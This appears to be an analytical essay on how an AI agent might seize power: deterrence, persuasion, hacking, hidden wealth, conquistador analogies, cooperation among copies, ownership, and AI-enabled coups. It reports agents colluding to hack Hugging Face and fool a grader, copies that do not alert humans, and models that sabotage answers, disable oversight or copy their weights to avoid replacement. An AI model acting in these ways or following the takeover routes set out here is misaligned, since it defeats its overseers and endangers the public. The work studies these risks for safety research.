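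Even a working weapon isn't enough to give an agent control, because nuclear states deter attacks by being able to strike back after a first strike. According to Pimpale, an attacker can escape this threat only if the victim's leaders can't or won't order retaliation, their weapons don't survive, or the retaliation harms nothing the attacker cares about. The last condition might be the easiest for a machine to meet. Carlsmith notes that an AI may have no "return address", meaning no known home or population for a state to threaten. An augmented human has a body and probably a family that a state could threaten. A machine still needs data centres and electricity, but it might keep them in several countries, including the one that wanted to retaliate.

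Destroying an opponent is also a poor way to rule while the agent depends on human workers. If it killed most people before it had robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, its computers would eventually stop. The extinction that MIRI expects therefore requires the agent to have replaced human labour already, or to be able to do so quickly with what it has built. Carlsmith says automated factories, vehicles and weapons would be much easier for a machine to control than ones that need people. The same agent could go from harmless to extremely dangerous from one decade to the next, without becoming more intelligent, because people had automated more of the economy.

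### Persuasion and intrusion

An AI that can persuade people needs only a way to communicate with them, because they can sign the contracts, open the doors and give the orders for it. Grace doubts most of the other routes to power but takes this one seriously. In one future she imagines, AI systems own nothing and can't vote, but they speak so movingly about their oppression that people might hand them power at any time. People hold back mainly because everyone knows what the systems would do with that power.

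*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from several hundred podcast interviews. In its reconstruction, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that an AI trying to persuade someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will act like a spam filter. He also argues that breakthroughs spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. His first claim depends on the second, because if one agent is far ahead of everything else, nobody's assistant will be as clever as that agent, and the filter may fail.

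However, defenders don't have to be smarter than the attacker. A bank can require two signatures on every large transfer, and an army can refuse to act on orders that arrive through an unfamiliar channel. Such rules force the agent to persuade several people who can check with each other. They also slow the agent down, because promotions, elections and friendships happen at human speed however quickly it thinks.

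The more accomplices a plan needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose 50 people know about a plan, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for the year is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the agent could choose and manage its accomplices well enough to reduce each person's chance of talking to 0.2%, the chance of keeping the plan secret for the year would rise to about 90%. Superhuman persuasion might therefore matter more for keeping a small group loyal than for converting the whole public. The agent could also hide the plan from most of its helpers, who would believe they were doing ordinary work for an ordinary company.

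Breaking into computer systems is probably the fastest route to power, because attacks travel at network speed and don't require a factory. It could give the agent money, private information, more computing power and control of automated equipment. Carlsmith stresses that the agent should be judged against the defences of its own time, which may also use advanced AI. An agent that looked unstoppable against today's networks might have much more trouble entering those of 2030.

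Taking over a computer also gives an agent power only over what that computer controls. An intruder who takes over an army's communications can confuse its soldiers but can't make them fight. Engineers can disconnect a power station and run parts of it by hand. These remedies depend on somebody noticing the intrusion, and they work badly against an agent that has spread to an unknown number of machines. Carlsmith gives that kind of spread as an example of a failure that would be very hard to correct, but he expects a laboratory that catches its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet to shut it down. The agent would be most vulnerable at the beginning, while it still ran on a few computers that its owner could find.

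### Wealth and allies

An agent could also grow rich by inventing and trading, and then buy what it needed. Christiano argued in the comments on a reading-group post by Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold increase in productivity. Even if a firm came to dominate the economy, he thought governments would be much more likely to confiscate its assets than the firm would be to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

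That is a strong objection to getting rich in public, but the agent might hide its wealth behind companies that seem unrelated, or buy influence before anyone thinks of confiscating anything. Christiano was answering another commenter, who had argued that an agent wouldn't need half the world economy if it controlled the right small part of it, such as the armies. The commenter replied with the example of the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses and controlled some of the police while disrupting the rest. Christiano did allow that if AI research quickly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth might end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely if it took most people by surprise.

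An agent also needs legal standing to hold money or property, or at least someone willing to act as a front. Grace argues that most of a person's power comes from their position in society, such as being a citizen, an employee or a president, and that people may decide not to give machines one. If a machine's earnings go to its owner, the machine gains nothing directly by working. An augmented human would have legal rights from the start, and could open a bank account or stand for election without deceiving anybody.

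The agent might gain a great deal of power just by being useful. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that can design vaccines, win wars and run election campaigns, and will do so for suitable rewards. During a pandemic, governments would face great pressure to use them, even if they suspected the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance. A candidate who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it. Each user would have a good reason to give the chimpanzees a little more influence, and nobody would have to decide to put them in charge.

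Such an alliance requires people who are already fighting or competing with one another and who think they can control the agent. The agent doesn't have to be stronger than all of humanity. Kokotajlo expects this kind of conflict to look more like humans against other humans with AI advisers than like humans against robots. By the end, the advisers might rule through the people who obey them.

### The precedents of Cortés and Pizarro

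Kokotajlo bases this picture on three conquests of the early 16th century. Cortés conquered the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The table follows Kokotajlo's account.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European force | About 500 men at landing | 168 men at arrival | Usually about 1,000 |
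| Technology | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, though some opponents had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox spread during the war | An epidemic was under way when he arrived | Played no part |
| Local divisions | Up to 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault | A civil war was just ending, and some Inca generals later joined him | Local conflicts supplied crucial allies |
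| Time | About two years to the final assault on the capital | About 40 years to complete control | About seven years to carry out his plan for the ports |

Technology mattered in all three cases, but Kokotajlo doubts that it explains them. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Pizarro presumably knew that Cortés had done this, while the Inca emperor had no reason to expect it.

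How much disease contributed is more contested. Readers objected that epidemics had destroyed American societies before the Spaniards fought them. The timing in Mexico weakens this objection, because smallpox began to spread only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and the Aztecs had driven him out of the capital. It also killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease probably mattered more in Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. Albuquerque succeeded without the help of an epidemic, but he wanted only ports and didn't try to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo allows for a narrower conclusion, that a small group with a moderate advantage can dominate a much larger region that is already in chaos.

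Local allies seem to have been the most important factor in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. By the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, at most roughly 1% of his army. Many of the allies had their own reasons to fight, including resentment of Aztec rule. They may well have thought they were using the Spaniards, who later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. An ambitious agent could do the same today by helping one side win a conflict and then turning on it.

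Kokotajlo is not a historian and said so when he first made the argument. He later reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. The surviving sources also need to be read with some care. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and made the local people look childlike. Writers with those motives had good reason to exaggerate how cleverly the Spanish had behaved, and Kokotajlo's explanation depends on that cleverness.

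Kokotajlo may have picked unusual cases, since many small expeditions in history must have ended with everyone dead. He replies that three men from the same corner of Europe succeeded within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third, and only then found Albuquerque. This makes pure luck less likely, but we still don't know how often a similar advantage would succeed elsewhere.

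The conquests show that an agent can take over without first being stronger than everyone else combined. But the conquistadors had advantages that a superintelligent agent might lack. They claimed to represent a powerful king, and Kokotajlo thinks this may be why Cortés and Pizarro got their first audiences. Their opponents had never met Europeans and couldn't get advice from other continents. Where the weaker side had time to study the threat, it sometimes did much better. Japan faced far superior Western navies in the 1850s, modernised its forces and stayed independent.

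The last row of the table also matters. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months, but his puppet ruler Manco Inca later escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain took about forty years to secure its control of Peru. If a takeover has to be irreversible, it may take much longer than capturing the government.

### Opposition and the time available

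Carlsmith argues that success depends on both the agent's capability and the strength of its opponents. MIRI replies that the agent could prepare many plans at once and would need only one to work. If ten plans each had a 10% chance of success and were independent, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. But the plans would not be independent. They would probably run on the same computers and depend on the same secrecy, and the discovery of one could expose the rest. Discovery could also prompt governments to shut down data centres or ban some kinds of AI, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power.

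This gives a capable agent a reason to wait until it expects to win. Failed attempts by weaker systems would warn people, but Carlsmith thinks such warnings may become rarer as systems get better at predicting which attempts humans would detect. A period without warnings could mean either that the danger had passed or that an agent was waiting. Other states might act before they knew which was true. Pimpale describes the argument that a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would attack the rival's AI project first, using sabotage or even missiles, both of which can disable data centres.

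The agent also has to finish taking over before its lead disappears. If ability doubles every week, a ten-week lead makes the agent about a thousand times as capable as its rival, but only while the doubling continues. Two years of weekly doublings would multiply ability by more than 10^31, which is hard to believe. At some point progress would slow, and ten weeks later the rival would reach the same level. An agent that needed two years to build factories would then face an equal long before they were ready.

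A fast leader would therefore have to stop its rivals first and build its own strength later. This fits Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage, which an actor has if it is able and willing to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Stopping rivals is a much smaller task than governing eight billion people. An agent might do it in weeks by breaking into the computers of a few laboratories or persuading a government to close those laboratories. It could then take years to replace human labour and disarm states, as long as nobody restarted a competing project.

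## What changes when the agent can be copied

An agent that had stopped its rivals would still have years of work to do, from running power stations to disarming states. One mind can't do all of that, and human helpers might quit, reveal its plans or change sides. A program can run more copies of itself instead. Each copy needs only a computer, and destroying one machine leaves the others running. When one copy learns a skill, a single update can pass it to all the rest, while a human apprentice needs years to learn it. The copies also start with the agent's own goals, so it has less need to check their loyalty.

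Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists copying among the ways digital minds could outdo people. Some advantages come from hardware, such as faster thinking, and others from self-improvement, such as redesigning one's own algorithms. Copying belongs to a cooperative group, along with better communication, skill transfer and what Sotala calls perfect cooperation. The list also includes human handicaps, such as biased reasoning. An augmented human might match a machine in some of these ways, but would still be one person in one body. "Perfect cooperation" is the most doubtful item, because it assumes copies would want to work together.

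### Why human rulers need supporters

According to selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), every leader depends on a "winning coalition", a group whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a dictatorship this might be a few dozen generals, police chiefs and party officials. They have interests of their own and may defect to a challenger who offers more, so the ruler must keep rewarding them. As the ruler ages, they also start looking for a successor.

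An augmented human would face the same problem, because such a person might outthink every general in the army but would still need the generals. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that in the future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best models. About ten minds would then make almost all the important decisions, although millions of programs would be running.

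Copying also changes the odds of keeping a plan secret. Each extra human accomplice adds a separate risk of exposure, but copies of an agent don't decide independently. If the original would never reveal the plan, 50,000 copies would keep it secret as reliably as 50. But if a certain argument would make the original confess, the same argument may work on every copy, and more copies make it more likely that one will hear it.

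A single fault can also destroy many copies at once. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that copies of a model may share both their infrastructure and their weights, the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves. In their mathematical model, people choose which systems to restore after such a failure, and systems that have helped people are more likely to be restored. This gives helpful behaviour an evolutionary advantage, but only while people can tell which systems were helpful. The advantage disappears once the systems can restore themselves well enough without people.

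### How many copies could run

The best-known estimate comes from Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2022. He wanted to show that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, simply by outnumbering people. Training a model usually takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has the chips to train a human-level system can also run a great many copies. The calculation is:

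copies for one year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds)

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. The first row of the table uses Karnofsky's assumptions of 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. The second row replaces his training figure with a published estimate for one of the largest models of 2025. The compute per copy in the third row is illustrative.

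| Training compute | Compute per second per copy | Copies for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 320 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^13 | about 1.6 million |

The first figure is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The second is roughly the staff of one very large technology company. The smaller figure shows that the chips behind a model from 2025 could not have supported a population as large as Karnofsky estimated. It doesn't refute his estimate, because he was describing a system that might exist around 2036.

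Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing a human-level system would need. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and his figure for running a copy was a tenth of the report's central one. Language models allow a more direct estimate, because producing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^13 operations per second, which gives the third row of the table. The real number of copies would be lower if the chips spent much of their time waiting for data, as they often do when a model is writing.

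Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an estimate of similar scale in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Based on the computing clusters projected for about 2027, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. He also expects each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software might limit this. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people.

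How much useful work this thinking would produce is less clear. OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours, so a copy of a present-day agent is not equivalent to a researcher. Copies of one mind may also have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes, and the thousandth copy would then add much less than the first. Copies doing AI research would also use chips that their experiments need.

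The largest deployments on a single problem have been much smaller than these ceilings. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous unsolved math problem in September 2026. An owner could run many more copies by using all its training chips for them, but it would have to stop training new models.

Karnofsky treats several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Even if people restricted human-level AI to a small share of the world's chips, a single escaped copy could break into some of the remaining machines or recruit someone to rent them. Karnofsky calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman. The number of copies running today is therefore a poor guide to the danger if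 the same model could run on millions of chips now used for other work.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examines how copies might behave towards one another. It considers emulations, which are human minds in software, and starts from the economics of employing them. An employer could train one emulation for a job, copy it a thousand times, delete the copies when the work was finished and start the next job from the saved original. This would be very cheap and would prevent the workers' loyalties from drifting over time. But it works well only if the copies accept deletion, because copies that fought for their own survival would be expensive to manage.

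Competition would therefore favour groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for it. Shulman called such a group a superorganism, because its members would behave somewhat like ants in a colony. He expected superorganisms to be more capable and better coordinated than ordinary organisations, which would increase the risk that they override human values. He also thought they could make global coordination problems easier to solve.

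Copies willing to die so that another copy could carry on working might spread even if most people wouldn't agree to this, and even if someone who woke up as the copy due for deletion might well change their mind. If one person in a million were willing, an employer could find that person and make as many copies as it liked. This argument is about what would spread under competition, and doesn't show how the copies of a particular person would treat each other. An ambitious politician's copies, for example, might all want to be president.

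### Whether copies are one agent

Kokotajlo's "ten minds" and Shulman's superorganisms both treat a large number of copies as a single actor. Sceptics have two objections.

Deployed AIs are rarely exact copies of one another. Competing companies train different models, and one company may adjust the same base model in several ways for different customers, so the variants could end up with different goals. These differences matter for the AI population as a whole, but they give little protection against a single company or agent that runs a million copies of one finished model. Even those copies would diverge as they worked on different tasks and remembered different things, but how much their goals would change is unknown.

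The other objection is that exact copies may have indexical preferences, which are preferences about oneself in particular. If two people both want to be king, their shared ambition makes them enemies. Similarly, two copies that each want a high score "for me" want different things, even though the same words describe both goals. A copy with such a preference might betray the others for a reward or to avoid deletion.

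If the agent's goal concerns the state of the world, this problem doesn't arise. An agent that wants as many factories as possible has no reason to care which of its copies builds them, so every copy gains when any of them succeeds.

Decision theory gives even selfish copies a reason to cooperate. Suppose two copies must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy therefore does better by betraying whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other betrays. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends betrayal.

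Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals. A copy that decides to cooperate has learned something about what an identical mind is likely to do. If p is the probability that both make the same choice, then:

value of cooperating = 3p

value of betraying = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating with exact copies, because it treats both choices as the output of a single calculation. Perrault and Wilder point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) that the three theories disagree about exactly when an agent should cooperate with its copies. As copies gather different experiences, p falls, and the evidential reason to cooperate may disappear.

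Sceptics reply that decision theory misses the main difficulty, because coordination mostly consists of passing on information, dividing up work and avoiding duplicated effort. Large organisations struggle with this even when everyone agrees about the goal. Sceptics also expect AIs to get better at it gradually, which would give people time to notice. The sceptics have a fair point about efficiency, but a takeover might not require very efficient cooperation. It might be enough for the copies to share what they learn and for none of them to warn a human.

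### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

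The agents were mainly trying to get passing grades. The exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the automated grader. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. METR had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, and each agent could have several labels. The analysts labelled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

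A shared interest therefore explains much of the cooperation. Each agent had its own exercise, but a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. That interest doesn't fully explain why agents usually gave away their discoveries without asking for anything in return, or why some ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. METR also noticed no free-riding. Several of the agents that ran these experiments believed that their own attempts had already failed. One that still had a very large budget left concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run a risky test and then tried to put it off, until a third agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". It seems to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it ran the test.

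The group behaved more like a hurried organisation than one mind. Its members chose names, handed out assignments and set up rules for vetoing one another's plans. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The veto rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. When some agents began to worry about impostors, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys so others could check who had written a message.

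This poor coordination did not stop the agents from joining in. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the plan accepted the veto. But METR found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Its search turned up between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that one copy will expose the others. Some had noticed no way to alert anyone, while others thought it wasn't their job.

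The attack lost momentum when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by the end of that day. METR suspects that some outside process shut the agents down. Whatever the cause, having many agents didn't protect the group, because they depended on the same infrastructure.

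We can't tell from METR's account whether the agents cooperated because they were copies or because they had the same problem to solve. Nearly all of them came from one model, so there is no group of unrelated models to compare them with. They may also have been following a habit from training, since an OpenAI researcher mentioned that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation itself was limited, because its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts, which made mistakes.

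Agents may not need to be copies of each other to collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel while they worked on a task with a larger group. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some collusion without being asked to collude. The printed example is fairly innocent: one agent claims a task and suggests that the other take a different one. The agents also often planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on the plan, so what agents say to each other may overstate what they will do.

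### Why cooperation does not reveal its motive

An agent may make a sacrifice for its copy because it cares about the copy for its own sake, expects the copy to pursue the same goals, hopes for a favour in return, or reasons that an identical mind will make the same choice. All of these motives can produce the same behaviour, but an agent that helps its copies only as a means to shared goals should stop when their goals diverge, while one that cares about the group should continue. People who want to break up a dangerous group of copies would need to know which motive the copies had.

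Perrault and Wilder try to separate the motives by changing one condition at a time. In their experiments, a model earns fictional credits by doing tasks, pays ten credits each round for its computing, and shuts down if it runs out. It then chooses between packages that give itself and another model different amounts of credit, or more and less attractive tasks. In some choices, the model can accept its own shutdown so that the other model receives 10,000 credits. In others, it can let the other model shut down in exchange for 100 credits.

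The other model may be described as the model's own "continuation" or "fork", a model with different weights but similar goals, or one that has mostly spent its spare resources on video games. In the basic version, the other model never learns about the decision. In a second, all choices are public, so models have a reason to build a reputation. In a third, the model learns that training will reward each model for its own credits, averaged over many simulated runs. An agent that expected its copies to reason as it does might then cooperate specifically with them.

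| Model | Choices stay private | Choices are public | Reward for own credits over many runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own; often accepted shutdown, but only for a continuation | Gave others more, but was no readier to accept shutdown | Became much less cooperative, even towards copies |
| GLM 5.3 | Broadly similar to Sol, with some reluctance to let any other model shut down | Gave more to models unlike itself | Became less cooperative towards every model |
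| Claude Fable 5.1 | Valued credits for nearly every model as highly as its own, and accepted shutdown for their sake | Changed little | Favoured its own copies over other models |

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown for a "continuation" but almost never for a "fork", although the prompts describe both as an instance with the same weights and the same memory of the conversation. Only the name differs, so either copy would be equally useful to Sol. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that Sol cares about models it sees as close to itself, and doesn't merely find them useful. The result also bears on the objection from indexical preferences, because changing one word changed which copies Sol counted as itself.

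Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone, so its kindness to copies in the basic version is little evidence that it treats copies differently. The main exception was the model that played video games, which it was more willing to let shut down. It singled out its own copies only in the third version, where cooperating with predictable partners would benefit it. In that version, the other two models tried to get as many credits as possible for themselves. So all three leading models sometimes help their copies, but they seem to do so for different reasons.

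These results may not carry over to other situations. The credits were fictional, and Perrault and Wilder stress that small changes in wording can greatly alter what present models do. Some models also suspected a test. GLM 5.3, for example, called the situation a test or simulation in 19% of the responses examined from the private version. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted as it did, because Sol's summaries often left out the factor that had changed its behaviour. Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have more stable attitudes to their copies, since companies want agents that work independently for long periods. The same experiments would then be more informative.

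### How copying can lower the risk

Engineers can test an AI agent by putting a copy in a staged situation where a takeover seems possible, seeing what it does, deleting it and trying again with a slightly different story. They can do this a thousand times without any copy remembering the earlier tests, which is impossible with a human who might become a dictator. The results apply to every copy that has the same weights and meets the same circumstances.

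Tests can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 10,000 tasks. A thousand independent tests would find no problem about 90% of the time, but a million copies doing one task each would misbehave about a hundred times. Such scattered failures would be more useful as a warning than dangerous as a takeover attempt. The danger is greater if the copies misbehave in response to something they would all notice together, such as a real chance of taking over. Tests can miss this trigger if the copies can tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

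Copying can also reduce a leader's advantage. If a rival steals the leading model or buys access to it, each of the rival's copies is as capable as each of the leader's, and the two sides differ mostly in how many copies they can run. A leader with 60% of the available chips could run only 1.5 times as many copies as a rival with 40%.

This balance depends on each side's copies working for that side. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if the AIs had their own goals and coordinated against people. The relevant comparison would then be between the total strength of all the AIs and that of humanity. If rivals ran the same model, its copies would probably share whatever goals it had, which would make such coordination easier. Using different models would make it less likely, but the rivals might then no longer be equally capable.

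The same difficulty affects the use of copies as guards. A company could have some copies of a model watch the others, since they would be clever enough to understand what they saw. METR did something close to this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident involving other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them, and it found that the copies doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive, and a second copy suggested that the first had been too harsh.

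## What changes when the agent is owned

A company can set some copies of a model to watch the others because it owns all of them. An owner is the person, firm or state with the legal right and the practical means to run, change or stop an agent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that current law treats AI systems like other software, as the property of whoever creates them. The owner may prompt, copy, limit, modify or destroy a system at will, and courts and police will act against anyone who interferes.

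The system itself has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. It can't make a contract that a court would enforce, and if someone pays it for its work, the owner can take the money. Practically every country allows corporations to make contracts, own property and sue in their own names, so the law doesn't reserve such rights for human beings. A legislature could extend the same rights to AI systems, but until one does, Salib and Goldstein expect judges to follow the written law.

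### The parts of ownership

Ownership includes at least four rights, and some would last longer than others as the agent became more capable than its owner.

| Right | What the owner needs to exercise it | What remains when the agent is far more capable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To take the agent's output | An agent that delivers its best work | The owner still receives the work but can't tell whether it is honest or complete |
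| To change the agent | Access to the weights and a way to check the result | The owner can still retrain the agent, but the agent may fake the result |
| To copy the agent | The weights and enough chips | The owner can still make copies, but so can anyone who steals the weights, or the agent itself |
| To stop the agent | Control of every machine it runs on | The owner can still stop it while it stays on known machines |

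The right to change the agent will probably fail first, because it can fail without anyone noticing. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from around the end of 2024 in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or copied what appeared to be their own weights to another server. The tests were staged, the models are now old, and none of them escaped. Still, the results show that a system may resist its owner's attempts to change it.

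The right to stop the agent should last longer, because an owner who can find all the agent's machines can cut off their electricity without understanding its reasoning.

Nobody has any of these rights over another person. An employer can buy some of an augmented human's work, but the human can resign, and the employer can't rewrite their goals, duplicate them or end their life. An augmented human also starts with the right to own things and sign contracts, and with the protection of the police, all of which an AI system lacks. A state can imprison such a person, but in most countries it first has to convince a court.

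An emulation would be a hard case. It would remember being a free person, but because it is software, the present rule might make it the property of the company that created it.

### Ownership as a restraint

An owner can limit the agent to a few computers, cut its connection to the internet, require human approval for its actions and switch it off, all without proof of wrongdoing. This is an advantage because the early signs of a takeover attempt would probably be ambiguous. An owner could delete a program on suspicion alone, whereas a government that suspected an augmented human of planning a coup would have to watch that person and gather evidence.

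Owners don't always notice what their agents are doing in time to stop them. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face throughout the attack, and this didn't prevent it, though some outside process seems to have eventually shut many of them down.

An owner who does notice may still have too little reason to act, because the owner gets the profits from running the agent while most of the danger falls on other people. Suppose that pausing an agent for a month would cost its owner $1 billion and have a 1% chance of preventing a disaster. For the world, the pause is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than $100 billion of damage. If the owner would bear only 5% of the damage, the pause is worthwhile for the owner only if the total damage would exceed $2 trillion.

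Salib and Goldstein point out that trying to shut an agent down has a similar problem. If a company tries and fails to shut down a misaligned system, the system has reason to act against everyone who might take the company's side, including the government and possibly all of humanity. The company gets the benefit if the shutdown succeeds, but people who had no say in the decision share the harm if it fails.

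### Ownership as a source of power

If the agent does obey its owner, the owner gains its abilities. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. According to Forethought, which published the report, the people most likely to stage a coup this way are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

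*AI-enabled coups*, like selectorate theory, starts from a ruler's need for supporters. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an order, and a would-be dictator who expects them to refuse may never give it. If AI systems do the same work, only those systems could refuse.

One danger is that institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. This could happen openly, for instance if a president replaced officials with AI systems that followed the president's instructions even when they were unlawful. The right to change an agent includes the right to choose whom it obeys, so a leader who controls the systems' training can make that choice for an entire workforce at once.

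An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. That person wouldn't have to own the system. An employee with enough access during training might be able to plant the loyalty, and every copy would then have it, including those used by ministries or armies. The official owner would keep paying for the agent and believing it was under control.

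The remaining danger is that senior people in an AI company or a government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power step by step until they could stage a coup. Outsiders would have no equally capable system to help them notice or resist. An owner can gain this exclusive access by not releasing a model, which companies already do for both good and bad reasons.

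Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Using several suppliers makes a secret loyalty less useful to a plotter, though not less common. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering a system with a secret loyalty. A government with one supplier then has a 5% chance that all its critical systems are disloyal. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to about 14%, but the chance that all three are disloyal falls to one in 8,000. This is a good trade if a coup needs most of the systems, and a bad one if a single system, such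 as the one that controls the missiles, would be enough.

### Does better alignment make misuse more likely?

A coup with AI requires systems that do what the plotters want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) raise the possibility that aligning a very capable system, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want, would only replace one danger with another. A misaligned system may take over for its own purposes, while whoever controls an aligned one may use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

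Companies often train a model by having people compare its answers, then adjusting it towards the answers those people prefer. The method works for whichever preferences the company chooses, so progress that helps a responsible company get an obedient assistant would also help a dictator get an obedient army. Aligning each system with its users wouldn't end conflict between the users either. Salib and Goldstein note that if two hostile groups each had a perfectly aligned AI, the AIs would be in conflict.

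But a rise in the risk of misuse doesn't mean that alignment makes takeover more likely overall. Let a be the chance that an agent obeys its operators, m the chance that a disobedient agent takes over, and h the chance that the operators of an obedient agent use it to take over. Then:

chance of takeover = (1 − a) × m + a × h

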